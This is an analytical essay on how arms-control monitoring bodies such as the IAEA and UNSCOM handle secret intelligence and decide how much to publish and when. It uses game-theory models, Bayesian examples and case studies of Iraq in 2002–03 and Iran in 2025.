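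An accused state needs details to defend itself. If a document describes engineers testing a detonator at a certain workshop in May 2003, an innocent state might be able to show that the workshop had closed in April. If it sees only a summary, it can do little but deny the charge. A guilty state would deny it too, so other governments learn almost nothing from the denial. But a guilty state that saw the whole document could invent a better story, and might work out who had leaked it.

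In October 2014 Russia's representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, called for the IAEA's staff to disclose the origin of any outside information they used and defend it in open discussion. Rauf and Kelley wanted the accuser to present its own case to the Board, with the accused state there to answer. They took the idea from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the test ban treaty, whose rules provide for similar hearings. A hearing would be much fairer to the accused, but a state that has to defend its evidence in front of the Board's 35 governments may decide to keep it to itself.

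Leaks can make a dispute like this worse. In November 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document containing calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had given it the document. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already examined the document, and that its staff had debated whether it was genuine. Iran's ambassador used the episode to argue that Western governments wanted safeguards to serve their intelligence services.

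Hibbs also notes that much depends on the Director General's judgement. ElBaradei decided in 2003 that intelligence about a revived Iraqi programme was not genuine, and the documents on uranium from Niger did turn out to be forgeries. Amano decided that the intelligence on Iran was authentic. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and continued some activities until 2009. That conclusion supports the main point of the Iran documents but doesn't show that every page was authentic.

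A later Iranian case, which relied less on documents, shows that a sound finding can look like a pretext if the state that supplied the tip then goes to war. Common Dreams' *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA*, an opinion article hostile to the agency, says the Board's June 2025 resolution against Iran originated in a 2018 Israeli intelligence report that named three undeclared sites. But inspectors had since found traces of uranium at several undeclared places, which gave them evidence that didn't come from Israel. Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the vote, and a week later Iran complained to the UN that Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, had undermined the agency's impartiality.

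### Inspectors as cover for spies

Intelligence can also flow from an international body to governments. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments for many of its staff and much of its equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. When Iraq kept hiding material, inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where the material was going.

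That eavesdropping was part of UNSCOM's own search. But in March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it for three years to spy on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and many people had dismissed this as an excuse for obstructing them, but the accusation turned out to be partly true.

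Inspections had already broken down before the report came out. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country. But the report made UNSCOM much harder to defend, and in December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their own governments. UN weapons inspectors didn't return to Iraq until November 2002.

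Even without hidden equipment, a government can learn whether its source was right by giving inspectors a tip and then hearing what they found. Rauf and Kelley insist that the IAEA must not give intelligence agencies this kind of feedback. Such feedback is hard to avoid completely, though, because the state that supplied the tip may sit on the Board and will read the same report as everyone else.

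### What a doubter can check

A monitoring body that keeps its sources secret can get more evidence, but doubters will find it harder to check its findings. Suppose a Board member thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret plant, and another government then says it has found one. The member believes that government would report a real plant 90% of the time, and would invent one 30% of the time if there was none. The accusation raises the member's estimate to about 43%.

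The monitoring body investigates and says it has confirmed the tip, but can't publish the evidence. If a member expects the body's staff to confirm 70% of true tips and only 5% of false ones, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the tip is true to 91%. A member that suspects the staff would confirm half of all false tips should raise its estimate to only 51% after the same announcement, and it can't find out whether its suspicion is fair.

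The best remedy is for inspectors to use a tip to find evidence they can collect themselves and, if necessary, let other laboratories test, as they could with the uranium particles in Syria. This is harder when the breach consists mostly of calculations and meetings, as much of Iran's alleged weapons work did, because inspectors may have nothing to sample and the finding still rests on documents that other governments can't examine.

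## How much to publish, and when

A monitoring body with sound evidence and no source to protect still has to decide how much to publish, and how soon. Governments can act together only on what they all know, which favours publishing everything immediately. But news of a breach can lead other states to cheat too, and detailed, up-to-date data can help them get away with it.

### When an enforcer hides a breach

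Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways that publicizing violations can lead to more of them. A state that learns many others are cheating may conclude that cheating would do little harm to its own reputation. And a state that learns that even one neighbour or enemy has a secret weapons programme may want weapons for protection.

Their model has three states. A may break the rules, E enforces them, and B is an onlooker that can't see what A does. If A cheats, E finds out and learns how severely it could punish A. E then publishes the breach or hides it. If E publishes, A can back down and escape punishment, or carry on and accept it. Finally, B decides whether to break the rules too. E wants as few violators as possible and, other things being equal, slightly prefers publishing a breach to hiding it, so it hides one only to prevent another.

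Suppose that complying with the rules is worth 5 to B. Nuclear weapons would be worth 2 to B for domestic reasons, plus another 6 as protection if A had them. B complies if it is sure that A is unarmed (2 is less than 5) and arms if it is sure that A is armed (8 is more than 5). If B is unsure, it complies as long as it thinks the chance that A is armed is below 50%. E can therefore keep B compliant by leaving it with enough doubt that A is armed.

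| | B would comply even if it knew | B would arm if it knew |
|---|---|---|
| A would back down | Publish | Publish |
| A would carry on | Publish | Hide |

Carnegie and Carson's mathematical model covers only the fear of an armed neighbour. They assume that a state's benefit from complying doesn't depend on how many others comply, which leaves out the effect of learning that cheating is common. They rely on research into behaviour such as tax evasion, and on historical documents, for that effect.

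### What American officials hid

To test the model, Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents on 13 cases of states pursuing nuclear weapons after 1967. They count a case as publicised even if the United States told other governments privately or leaked the information to the press. By that standard, the United States publicised eight cases and hid five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, American officials thought the state wouldn't give in and that other states might respond with weapons of their own.

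By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make Israel give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries farther away would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme secret. The New York Times reported on it the following year, but officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to hold other states back.

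American officials expected pressure to work on South Korea. In 1975 they quietly warned possible suppliers about South Korea's weapons programme, leaked the story to newspapers, and threatened to cut loans and $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. American officials didn't expect Brazil to back down, but they publicised its programme too because the danger of a chain reaction among other countries seemed low. Argentina, Brazil's main rival, was already in talks with it about keeping nuclear energy peaceful.

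All 13 cases fit the model, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because much depends on whether officials thought a state would give in. Officials who had already decided to protect a state might have described pressure as hopeless to justify the decision. Friendship alone can't explain the pattern, since India and Iraq weren't American allies, though Carnegie and Carson accept that the United States had several reasons to hide Pakistan's programme. The documents are good evidence that officials worried about publicity, but they can't show that publicity would have spread nuclear weapons.

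### What silence costs

If B knows that E sometimes hides breaches, E's silence gives it little reassurance. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that A has a secret programme of the kind E would hide. E's silence leaves that estimate unchanged, and 60% is high enough for B to arm, even if A has done nothing. If E always published, silence would prove A's innocence and B would comply.

E can't avoid this problem by promising to publish everything, because it will have a strong reason to break the promise once it finds a breach that it can't reverse and that others would copy. Carnegie and Carson warn that concealment can therefore erode compliance over time, even if each decision to conceal prevents a breach. They suggest that the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War, which also exposed the earlier American silence about it, may have helped persuade governments to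 strengthen the IAEA.

In an online appendix, Carnegie and Carson compare E with a monitor such as the IAEA that cannot choose to hide a breach. States can trust such a monitor's silence more, but it will publish even breaches that nobody can reverse. The better choice depends on how common those breaches are and how many states would copy them. A body with fixed publication rules probably suits a treaty whose members mostly comply, because most of what it publishes will then be reassuring.

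### Waiting for more evidence

A body that intends to publish everything can still choose when to do so. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of lowering the interest rate in a repeated game (which makes the future matter more), shortening the time between decisions, and shortening the delay before players see the accumulated evidence. All three changes have the same effect when players see one another's moves exactly. When players see only noisy signals of those moves, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

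Waiting helps for the same reason that pooling readings from several states does. Suppose a body checks a state every quarter, and a quarter looks bad 10% of the time if the state complies and 90% of the time if it cheats. If other governments punish every bad quarter, they will punish an innocent state at least once in 34% of years (1 − 0.9⁴). If they wait until the end of the year and punish only when all four quarters look bad, that falls to 0.01% (0.1⁴).

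But a state that cheats in just one quarter now runs almost no risk. The chance of four bad quarters rises only from 0.01% to 0.09% (0.9 × 0.1³), so only an enormous penalty would deter it. The table gives the smallest penalty that removes the temptation to cheat, with the gain from one quarter's cheating set to 1 and discounting ignored.

| When governments punish | Years with a false punishment | Added risk from cheating in one quarter | Penalty needed | Average yearly cost of false punishments |
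|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every bad quarter | 34% | 80 points | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| At year's end, after two or more bad quarters | 5.2% | 19 points | 5.1 | 0.27 |
| At year's end, after three or more | 0.37% | 2.2 points | 46 | 0.17 |
| At year's end, after four | 0.01% | 0.08 points | 1,250 | 0.13 |

Stricter standards of proof reduce the total harm from false punishments, even though each punishment is heavier. How strict the standard can be depends on how heavy a penalty states can impose. In the laboratory game described earlier, a player gained 0.36 by cheating and lost at most 9, or 25 times as much, from a permanent breakdown. If real penalties have a similar limit, governments could wait for two bad quarters before punishing, but not three.

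The body would also have to keep each quarter's result secret until the end of the year. Under the two-quarter rule, an honest state gets good results in all of the first three quarters in 73% of years. If it saw those results as they came in, it would know that it could cheat in the fourth quarter without being punished, because one bad result wouldn't be enough to trigger punishment.

The value of this secrecy depends on how states punish. Pearce and colleagues studied strategies that treat all players alike, so everyone loses when cooperation breaks down. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, allowed punishments that move benefits from the suspected cheat to the other players, which is possible when the signals show who cheated. A false alarm then wastes much less, and patient players gain little from keeping results secret. For example, if players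 become so patient that the weight they put on the present falls from 1% to 0.01%, the shortfall from full cooperation in games with a fixed list of possible moves shrinks about tenfold if they see every signal, and not much faster if they see none. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution that the difference may be larger when players are less patient.

A treaty body would gain most from waiting to publish if it couldn't tell who was responsible for a breach, or if the only realistic response was for everyone to abandon the treaty. If governments could aim sanctions at one state and compensate the others, early publication would do them less harm.

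### Breaches that finish before the report

The quarterly example treats a year of cheating as four separate breaches, but some breaches happen once and can't be undone. Suppose a state seizes declared plutonium and needs three months to turn it into a bomb. If it starts at a random time and the body reports once a year, there is a 75% chance that it finishes the bomb before the next report. A state that can choose when to start will do so just after a report and finish nine months before the next one. With quarterly reports, the next report would come out just as the state finished the bomb, which is still too late to stop it.

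Faster publication doesn't help if detection is slow. The IAEA began its yearly safeguards reports in 1977. Carnegie and Carson quote an assessment that in that period the agency could take up to six months to notice a seizure of declared fuel. Even monthly reports could have omitted the theft for that long.

A nuclear test is over too quickly for publication to interrupt it, but a quick report can still get inspectors to the site before the xenon-133 from the test decays. After three months, less than a hundred-thousandth of it would be left.

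### Detail that helps a cheat choose the moment

Illegal cartels face much the same problem as arms control treaties, because their members can't go to court over a broken promise. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes several that shared less data among their members than they could have. Members of a graphite cartel in Italy passed round a calculator, and each secretly entered its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes at first circulated each firm's figures. From 1998 it sent them to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, first monthly and later quarterly.

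In many of these cartels, each firm had promised to stay out of the others' territory. Detailed data can help such a cartel catch intruders and set prices that suit current demand. But a potential intruder can also use it to see when a rival's market is booming and what price would undercut the rival. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if firms can always detect an intruder, and can set their own prices without knowing about other markets, more detailed data makes the agreement harder to keep.

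If firms sometimes miss an intruder, they do best with a moderate amount of data. In one example, a firm with no data on its rival's market has to guess when to invade, but the rival notices the invasion only if it loses sales. With full data, the rival notices every invasion, but the intruder can wait until it is certain to succeed. With a moderate amount, an intruder might misjudge the market, win nothing and still be caught, and that risk helps to deter it.

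Past behaviour can reveal future behaviour even when market conditions never change. In another example, a firm has to alternate between low prices, which keep rivals out, and high prices, which make its restraint worthwhile. A rival that sees this month's low price knows a high one is coming and invades when it does. If a go-between hides the pattern, the rival can never be more than 50% sure of a high price, and stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149 in their basic version, so the example shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common.

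The evidence from real cartels is suggestive. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals had also divided up the market, compared with 10 of 20 others, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Firms may have preferred totals simply because they didn't want rivals to see their figures. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) gives more direct support. It describes a bidding ring that, when it feared cheating, kept the winning bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose. A firm that wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and might lose the contract anyway.

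A monitoring body could reveal similar information about gaps in its coverage. Suppose a network detects a small nuclear test 90% of the time when all its stations are working, but only 40% of the time when a key station is down, which happens one day in ten. A state that doesn't know when the station is down faces an 85% chance of detection, while one that can see outages in the live data can wait for one and face only a 40% chance.

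Publishing the data a week late would remove that advantage, unless the station is on the state's own territory, where its own technicians run it. But other governments would then have to wait a week before they could ask questions or request an inspection based on the data. Unannounced inspections avoid this trade-off because the body can keep its plans secret beforehand and still report its findings promptly.

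### Continuous, quarterly or annual

The three schedules compare as follows for a body that detects breaches quickly:

| | Continuous data | Quarterly reports | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for news of a detected breach | Hours or days | 3 months | 12 months |
| A three-month breach that starts just after a report | Still under way when the news arrives | Ending when the news arrives | Over for nine months |
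| Gaps in coverage that a cheat can see | Today's | Last quarter's | Last year's |
| Evidence behind each report | Often a single signal | Three months of signals | A year of signals |

Continuous data is most useful when governments can still stop a breach or collect evidence that will soon disappear. It is riskier when each signal is weak and governments react to every one. If a body issued weekly verdicts with the same 10% false alarm rate, an innocent state would face at least one false accusation in 99.6% of years. Annual reports suit slow breaches, such as a gradual build-up of material, where a few months' delay matters less than getting the answer right.

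A body can release different kinds of information on different schedules. It could send measurements to governments at once, issue its verdict after a year of evidence, and hold back details of outages until it has repaired the equipment. If the evidence was strong enough, it could raise an urgent alarm before the year was up. But governments that already have the measurements can reach their own verdicts in the first week, so the body's later verdict will prevent false punishments only if those governments have agreed to wait for it.

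## Why the same finding convinces one great power and not another

Two great powers, A and B, belong to an arms control treaty, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that a third state is breaking it. The treaty's monitoring body then reports a breach, and both governments read the same report.

A thinks the body reports 90% of real breaches and wrongly accuses an innocent state 10% of the time. B agrees about the real breaches. But B thinks the staff are prejudiced against the accused state, and would report a breach 70% of the time even if there was none. Bayes' rule gives the belief that each power should hold after the report:

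belief = (prior × chance of a report if guilty) ÷ (prior × chance of a report if guilty + (1 − prior) × chance of a report if innocent)

A now puts the probability of a breach at 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. B puts it at 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%, which is barely different from its earlier estimate. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

B would need nine independent reports to reach the 50% that A reaches after one. But if prejudice is the problem, further reports from the same staff wouldn't be independent, so repeating the accusation would achieve little.

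A power can also have the opposite doubt, that the inspectors miss too much. The table adds such a power, again starting from 10%.

| What the power thinks of the body | Chance of a report if guilty | Chance of a report if innocent | Belief after a report | Belief after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Too quick to accuse | 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Too slow to accuse | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |

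A power that thinks the inspectors are too slow to accuse would find an accusation very convincing, but would get little reassurance from a clean report.

### When one power knows that the other doubts

Suppose sanctions work only if A and B both join. Joining costs each of them 3, and stopping a real breach is worth 10 to each. A thinks there is a 50% chance that the breach is real, so it expects to gain 2 from joint sanctions (50% of 10, minus 3). B puts the chance at 12.5%, so it expects to lose 1.75 (12.5% of 10, minus 3) and stays out. A knows this, and sanctioning alone would cost it 3 and achieve nothing, so A stays out too.

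Even if the report is common knowledge and both powers trust it, they can fail to act when that trust is not itself common knowledge. Suppose B has quietly come to trust the body and, like A, puts the chance of a breach at 50%. Both would now gain from joint sanctions. But A should join only if it is at least 60% sure that B will (60% of 5 is 3). If A remembers B's old complaints and thinks B is only 50% likely to join, it stays out. B can work this out, so it stays out too.

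In theory, the powers could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to punish after any report, whatever each believes. But B has little reason to sign if it expects the body to accuse innocent states 70% of the time.

A power can also exaggerate its doubts. If it doesn't want to punish a friend, it may find it easier to criticise the inspectors than to admit that it would tolerate a breach. Other governments can't easily tell whether its doubts are sincere.

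### Would a neutral body be believed?

Making the monitoring body neutral may not be enough to convince rival powers. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that parties to a dispute will sometimes believe a biased mediator and ignore a neutral one.

In Kydd's model, one state holds something another wants, such as territory. The holder doesn't know whether the challenger would fight, and can offer it a share to avoid war. A mediator has some extra information about this, though it may be wrong, and advises the holder.

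With the values in Kydd's illustrations, the holder would offer 58% of the territory if told that the challenger was likely to fight, and 50% if told that it wasn't. Suppose the mediator thinks the challenger probably won't fight. If the mediator says so, the holder makes the smaller offer, and the chance of war is 20% because the mediator could be wrong. If the mediator lies, the holder makes the larger offer, and the chance of war falls to about 3%.

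A mediator who only wants peace will always warn of war. The side being warned can foresee this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

The holder can trust a mediator who also wants the holder to keep the territory, because such a mediator wouldn't recommend a needless concession. In this example, the mediator has to care about the territory at least 78% as much as the holder does. But if the mediator cares more than about 138% as much, the holder can no longer trust them, because they would hide a real danger of war to prevent any concession.

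Kydd illustrates the argument with two attempts at mediation. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Galtieri had reason to doubt it because Haig sympathised with Britain. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, warned Milošević that NATO might invade, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. He had more reason to believe this warning because Russia was friendly to Serbia. Two cases can't prove the theory, and Kydd mentions an alternative view that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

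The argument bears on Park's assumption that the WTO has no reason to lie. Inspectors may have no stake in a dispute and still want to prevent a war. If they expect an accusation to lead to bombing, they have a reason to play down the evidence, and a government that favours bombing will suspect them of doing so.

Unlike Kydd's mediator, who offers only words that the side hearing them can't check, a monitoring body can release its recordings or let other laboratories test its samples. It also gives every member the same report, and its staff would lose credibility in many other cases if they were caught lying in one. Kydd's argument therefore applies best to judgements that outsiders can't check, such as those that rest on secret documents or concern a government's intentions.

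It also suggests that a body might be more convincing if each power trusted some of its staff than if all of its staff seemed neutral. If inspectors accused a friend of China, a Chinese inspector who had seen the raw evidence and agreed with the finding might persuade Beijing more easily than a Swiss one.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. On 8 November the UN Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors began work there on 27 November. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. ElBaradei's IAEA inspectors looked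 for work on nuclear weapons.

Blix's reports gave each side something to use. On 27 January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq was giving inspectors prompt access but didn't seem to have genuinely accepted that it had to disarm. Iraq also couldn't account for large quantities of old weapons material, including about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but said he couldn't rule out that they did. By then his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. They had found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that could fly farther than the UN allowed. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March.

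The United States presented its own evidence on 5 February, when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed the Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations. Powell said some of the photographs showed Iraq clearing chemical weapons out of a depot before inspectors arrived. Blix replied nine days later that the movements at the site could just as easily have been routine.

ElBaradei was more definite about the nuclear evidence. On 7 March he said that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American officials had claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

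ElBaradei also told the Council that documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". The United States had given the IAEA copies in February, after President Bush told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. IAEA staff compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government and soon found crude mistakes. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

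The White House admitted in July that the claim should not have been in Bush's speech. A British inquiry in 2004 defended it on the grounds that Britain had other intelligence about an Iraqi approach to Niger. Even so, the IAEA had shown that anyone could check the documents against public information and that the American government had passed them on without catching the mistakes.

The IAEA's report did not change American policy. On 16 March 2003 Vice President Cheney said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had a record of underestimating Iraq. He had a point about the years before the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors mostly visited declared sites, but by then they could go anywhere without notice.

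Suppose two governments thought there was an 80% chance that Iraq had banned weapons. One expected inspectors to miss such weapons 70% of the time, and the other only 10%. If the inspectors found none, the sceptical government should still be 74% sure that Iraq had them, while the trusting one should be only 29% sure.

It may also be that no report would have mattered. According to the minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service said after recent talks in Washington that war was now seen there as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy".

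France, Russia, Germany and China wanted inspections to continue, and Blix had said the remaining work would take months rather than years. On 17 March, the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking the Council's approval for war. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its hidden stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. It found no new stockpiles, but concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. In 2005 a commission appointed by Bush called American intelligence "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

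### Facts, implications and responses

In the debate over Iraq, governments disagreed about three things. The first was the facts, such as whether the Niger documents were genuine. The second was what the agreed facts implied. Everyone accepted that Iraq couldn't account for some chemical agent, but the United States took this as a sign of hidden weapons and Blix took it as a gap in the records. The third was how to respond, since a government could believe that Iraq had chemical weapons and still prefer inspections to an invasion.

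Better monitoring can settle many disputes about facts. It helps less with disputes about what those facts imply, unless governments have agreed in advance what would count as a breach, and it can do little about disputes over how to respond.

Two governments can read the same report, draw the same conclusion from it, and still disagree about whether to attack. Suppose both think there is a 20% chance that a state is about to build a bomb. One thinks that failing to stop the bomb would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary war, so it should attack if the chance is above 10%. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so it should attack only if the chance is above 50%.

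### What the inspectors found in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump pulled the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran then expanded its programme and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

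The IAEA was also investigating much older activities. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Grossi told the Board in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three sites Iran had never declared. He said that Iran had tried to clean up the sites and had not given technically credible explanations. The IAEA concluded that the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, but it couldn't determine whether nuclear material from that programme was still outside safeguards.

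The same assessment reported "no credible indications" that such a programme was still going on, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed. Governments could therefore cite it to argue either that Iran had broken the rules and still wasn't explaining how, or that inspectors had no evidence it was building a bomb.

Iran disputed the facts in a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said it had declared all its nuclear material and that sabotage had probably contaminated the sites. It objected that much of the case came from Israel, which it called an enemy that had assassinated Iranian scientists. It also said that in 2015 the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities, that inspectors were raising some accusations for the first time without showing Iran the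 documents, and that the NPT doesn't forbid enrichment to 60%.

Some of these objections are reasonable, including the ones about enrichment and unseen documents. But the Board's 2015 decision didn't release Iran from its duty to account for nuclear material, and inspectors themselves collected the particles in 2019 and 2020. Sabotage is possible, but Iran offered only "clues" from its security services and promised more documents later.

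### The vote of 12 June 2025

On 12 June the Board passed a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The resolution found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). The Board faulted Iran for failing to cooperate and to account for old material, but did not find that it was making a weapon.

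Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reports 19 votes in favour and 3 against, with 11 abstentions and 2 members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and the abstainers included Brazil, South Africa, India and Egypt.

The sponsors argued that Iran had had plenty of time. The UK government (2025) said Iran had had "every opportunity" to explain itself since 2019, and the Board had already passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate.

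China's published argument was about how to respond rather than about the particles. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, said that only diplomacy could settle the issue and urged members to oppose any action that would provoke confrontation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Permanent Representative of China to the IAEA Ambassador Li Song*, 2025). Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said the resolution lacked "wide and convincing support" (TASS, *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution*). The resolution easily had the majority it needed, but Ulyanov was right that 16 of the 35 members had not supported it.

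People could accept the IAEA's facts and still oppose the vote. The Arms Control Association called the evidence of past violations clear, but warned before the meeting that a resolution would put US-Iran talks at risk. Iran was likely to respond with more enrichment or less cooperation, as it had done before.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran the next day. In a statement published by Israel Hayom (2025), Netanyahu said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken "steps to weaponize" it. Inspectors had verified the stockpile, so it was not in dispute, but the claim about weaponisation came from Israeli intelligence.

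American intelligence agencies read the situation differently. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, had not authorised one. When reporters asked Trump about this on 17 June, he said, "I don't care what she said", according to Michigan Public's *Israeli and U.S. intelligence differ on status of Iran's nuclear program* (2025). He thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* records that Gabbard later said she and Trump were saying the same thing.

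The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a state can be close to a bomb without having decided to build one. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. David Albright, who heads an American institute that tracks Iran's programme, thought that before the attack Iran could probably have made a crude bomb in about six months.

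A government might build up such a stockpile because it wanted a bomb or something to trade in negotiations. If the stockpile is about equally likely in either case, by Bayes' rule it should hardly change any government's view of Iran's intentions. Israel had long assumed the worst about Iran, and could point to Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that inspectors can verify large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem and expects similar problems with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the largest data centres, for example, but not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The United States and Israel did disagree mainly about the last mile, but Brundage overstates the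 agreement on the rest in thinking that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, since Iran itself rejected them.

On 21 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, all declared sites under safeguards. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that neither the United States nor Israel presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Grossi had said on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one, and he condemned attacks on nuclear facilities. China called the American strikes "egregious and unprecedented" in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song at the Emergency Meeting* (Li, 2025).

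Israel's best argument for the strikes was that if Iran could make a bomb within months of deciding to, and could hide the decision, a government that waited for proof might get it too late. A small country that expected a nuclear attack might reasonably act on a low probability. The best argument against the strikes was that nobody had shown that Iran had made that decision, and that bombing might persuade it to make a bomb while driving out the inspectors who could detect one.

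### Back to separate national readings

Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants, in an address published by the Miller Center. With no inspectors at the sites, other officials gave very different estimates, which Davenport collected:

| Source | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early classified report | "Maybe a few months" |
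| Grossi | Iran could enrich uranium again in months |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years |
| Gabbard | Years to rebuild the three sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" |

Some of the gap comes from measuring different things, since restarting a few centrifuges is easier than rebuilding a plant. But before the strikes, inspectors measured Iran's uranium and reported one figure to everyone. Afterward, each government had to rely mainly on its own satellites and spies. Vice President Vance admitted that the United States didn't know whether the strikes had destroyed the stockpile.

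At the start of July, a new Iranian law halted cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. President Pezeshkian said that Iran had lost trust in the agency, mainly because it had not condemned the United States and Israel for the attacks. Grossi had condemned attacks on nuclear facilities, but in general terms.

In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). They still couldn't visit the bombed sites or check the highly enriched uranium. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information about both. Eghtesad Online (2025) reported that China, Russia and Niger voted against it and 12 members abstained. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement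 over.

### Sanctions that only some governments recognise

The 2015 deal with Iran included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions it had lifted. If a member of the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The procedure was designed so that no country could veto their return.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment and on its stock of uranium. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and also got only four votes. The three European governments and the United States consider the sanctions to have returned on 27 September, New York time.

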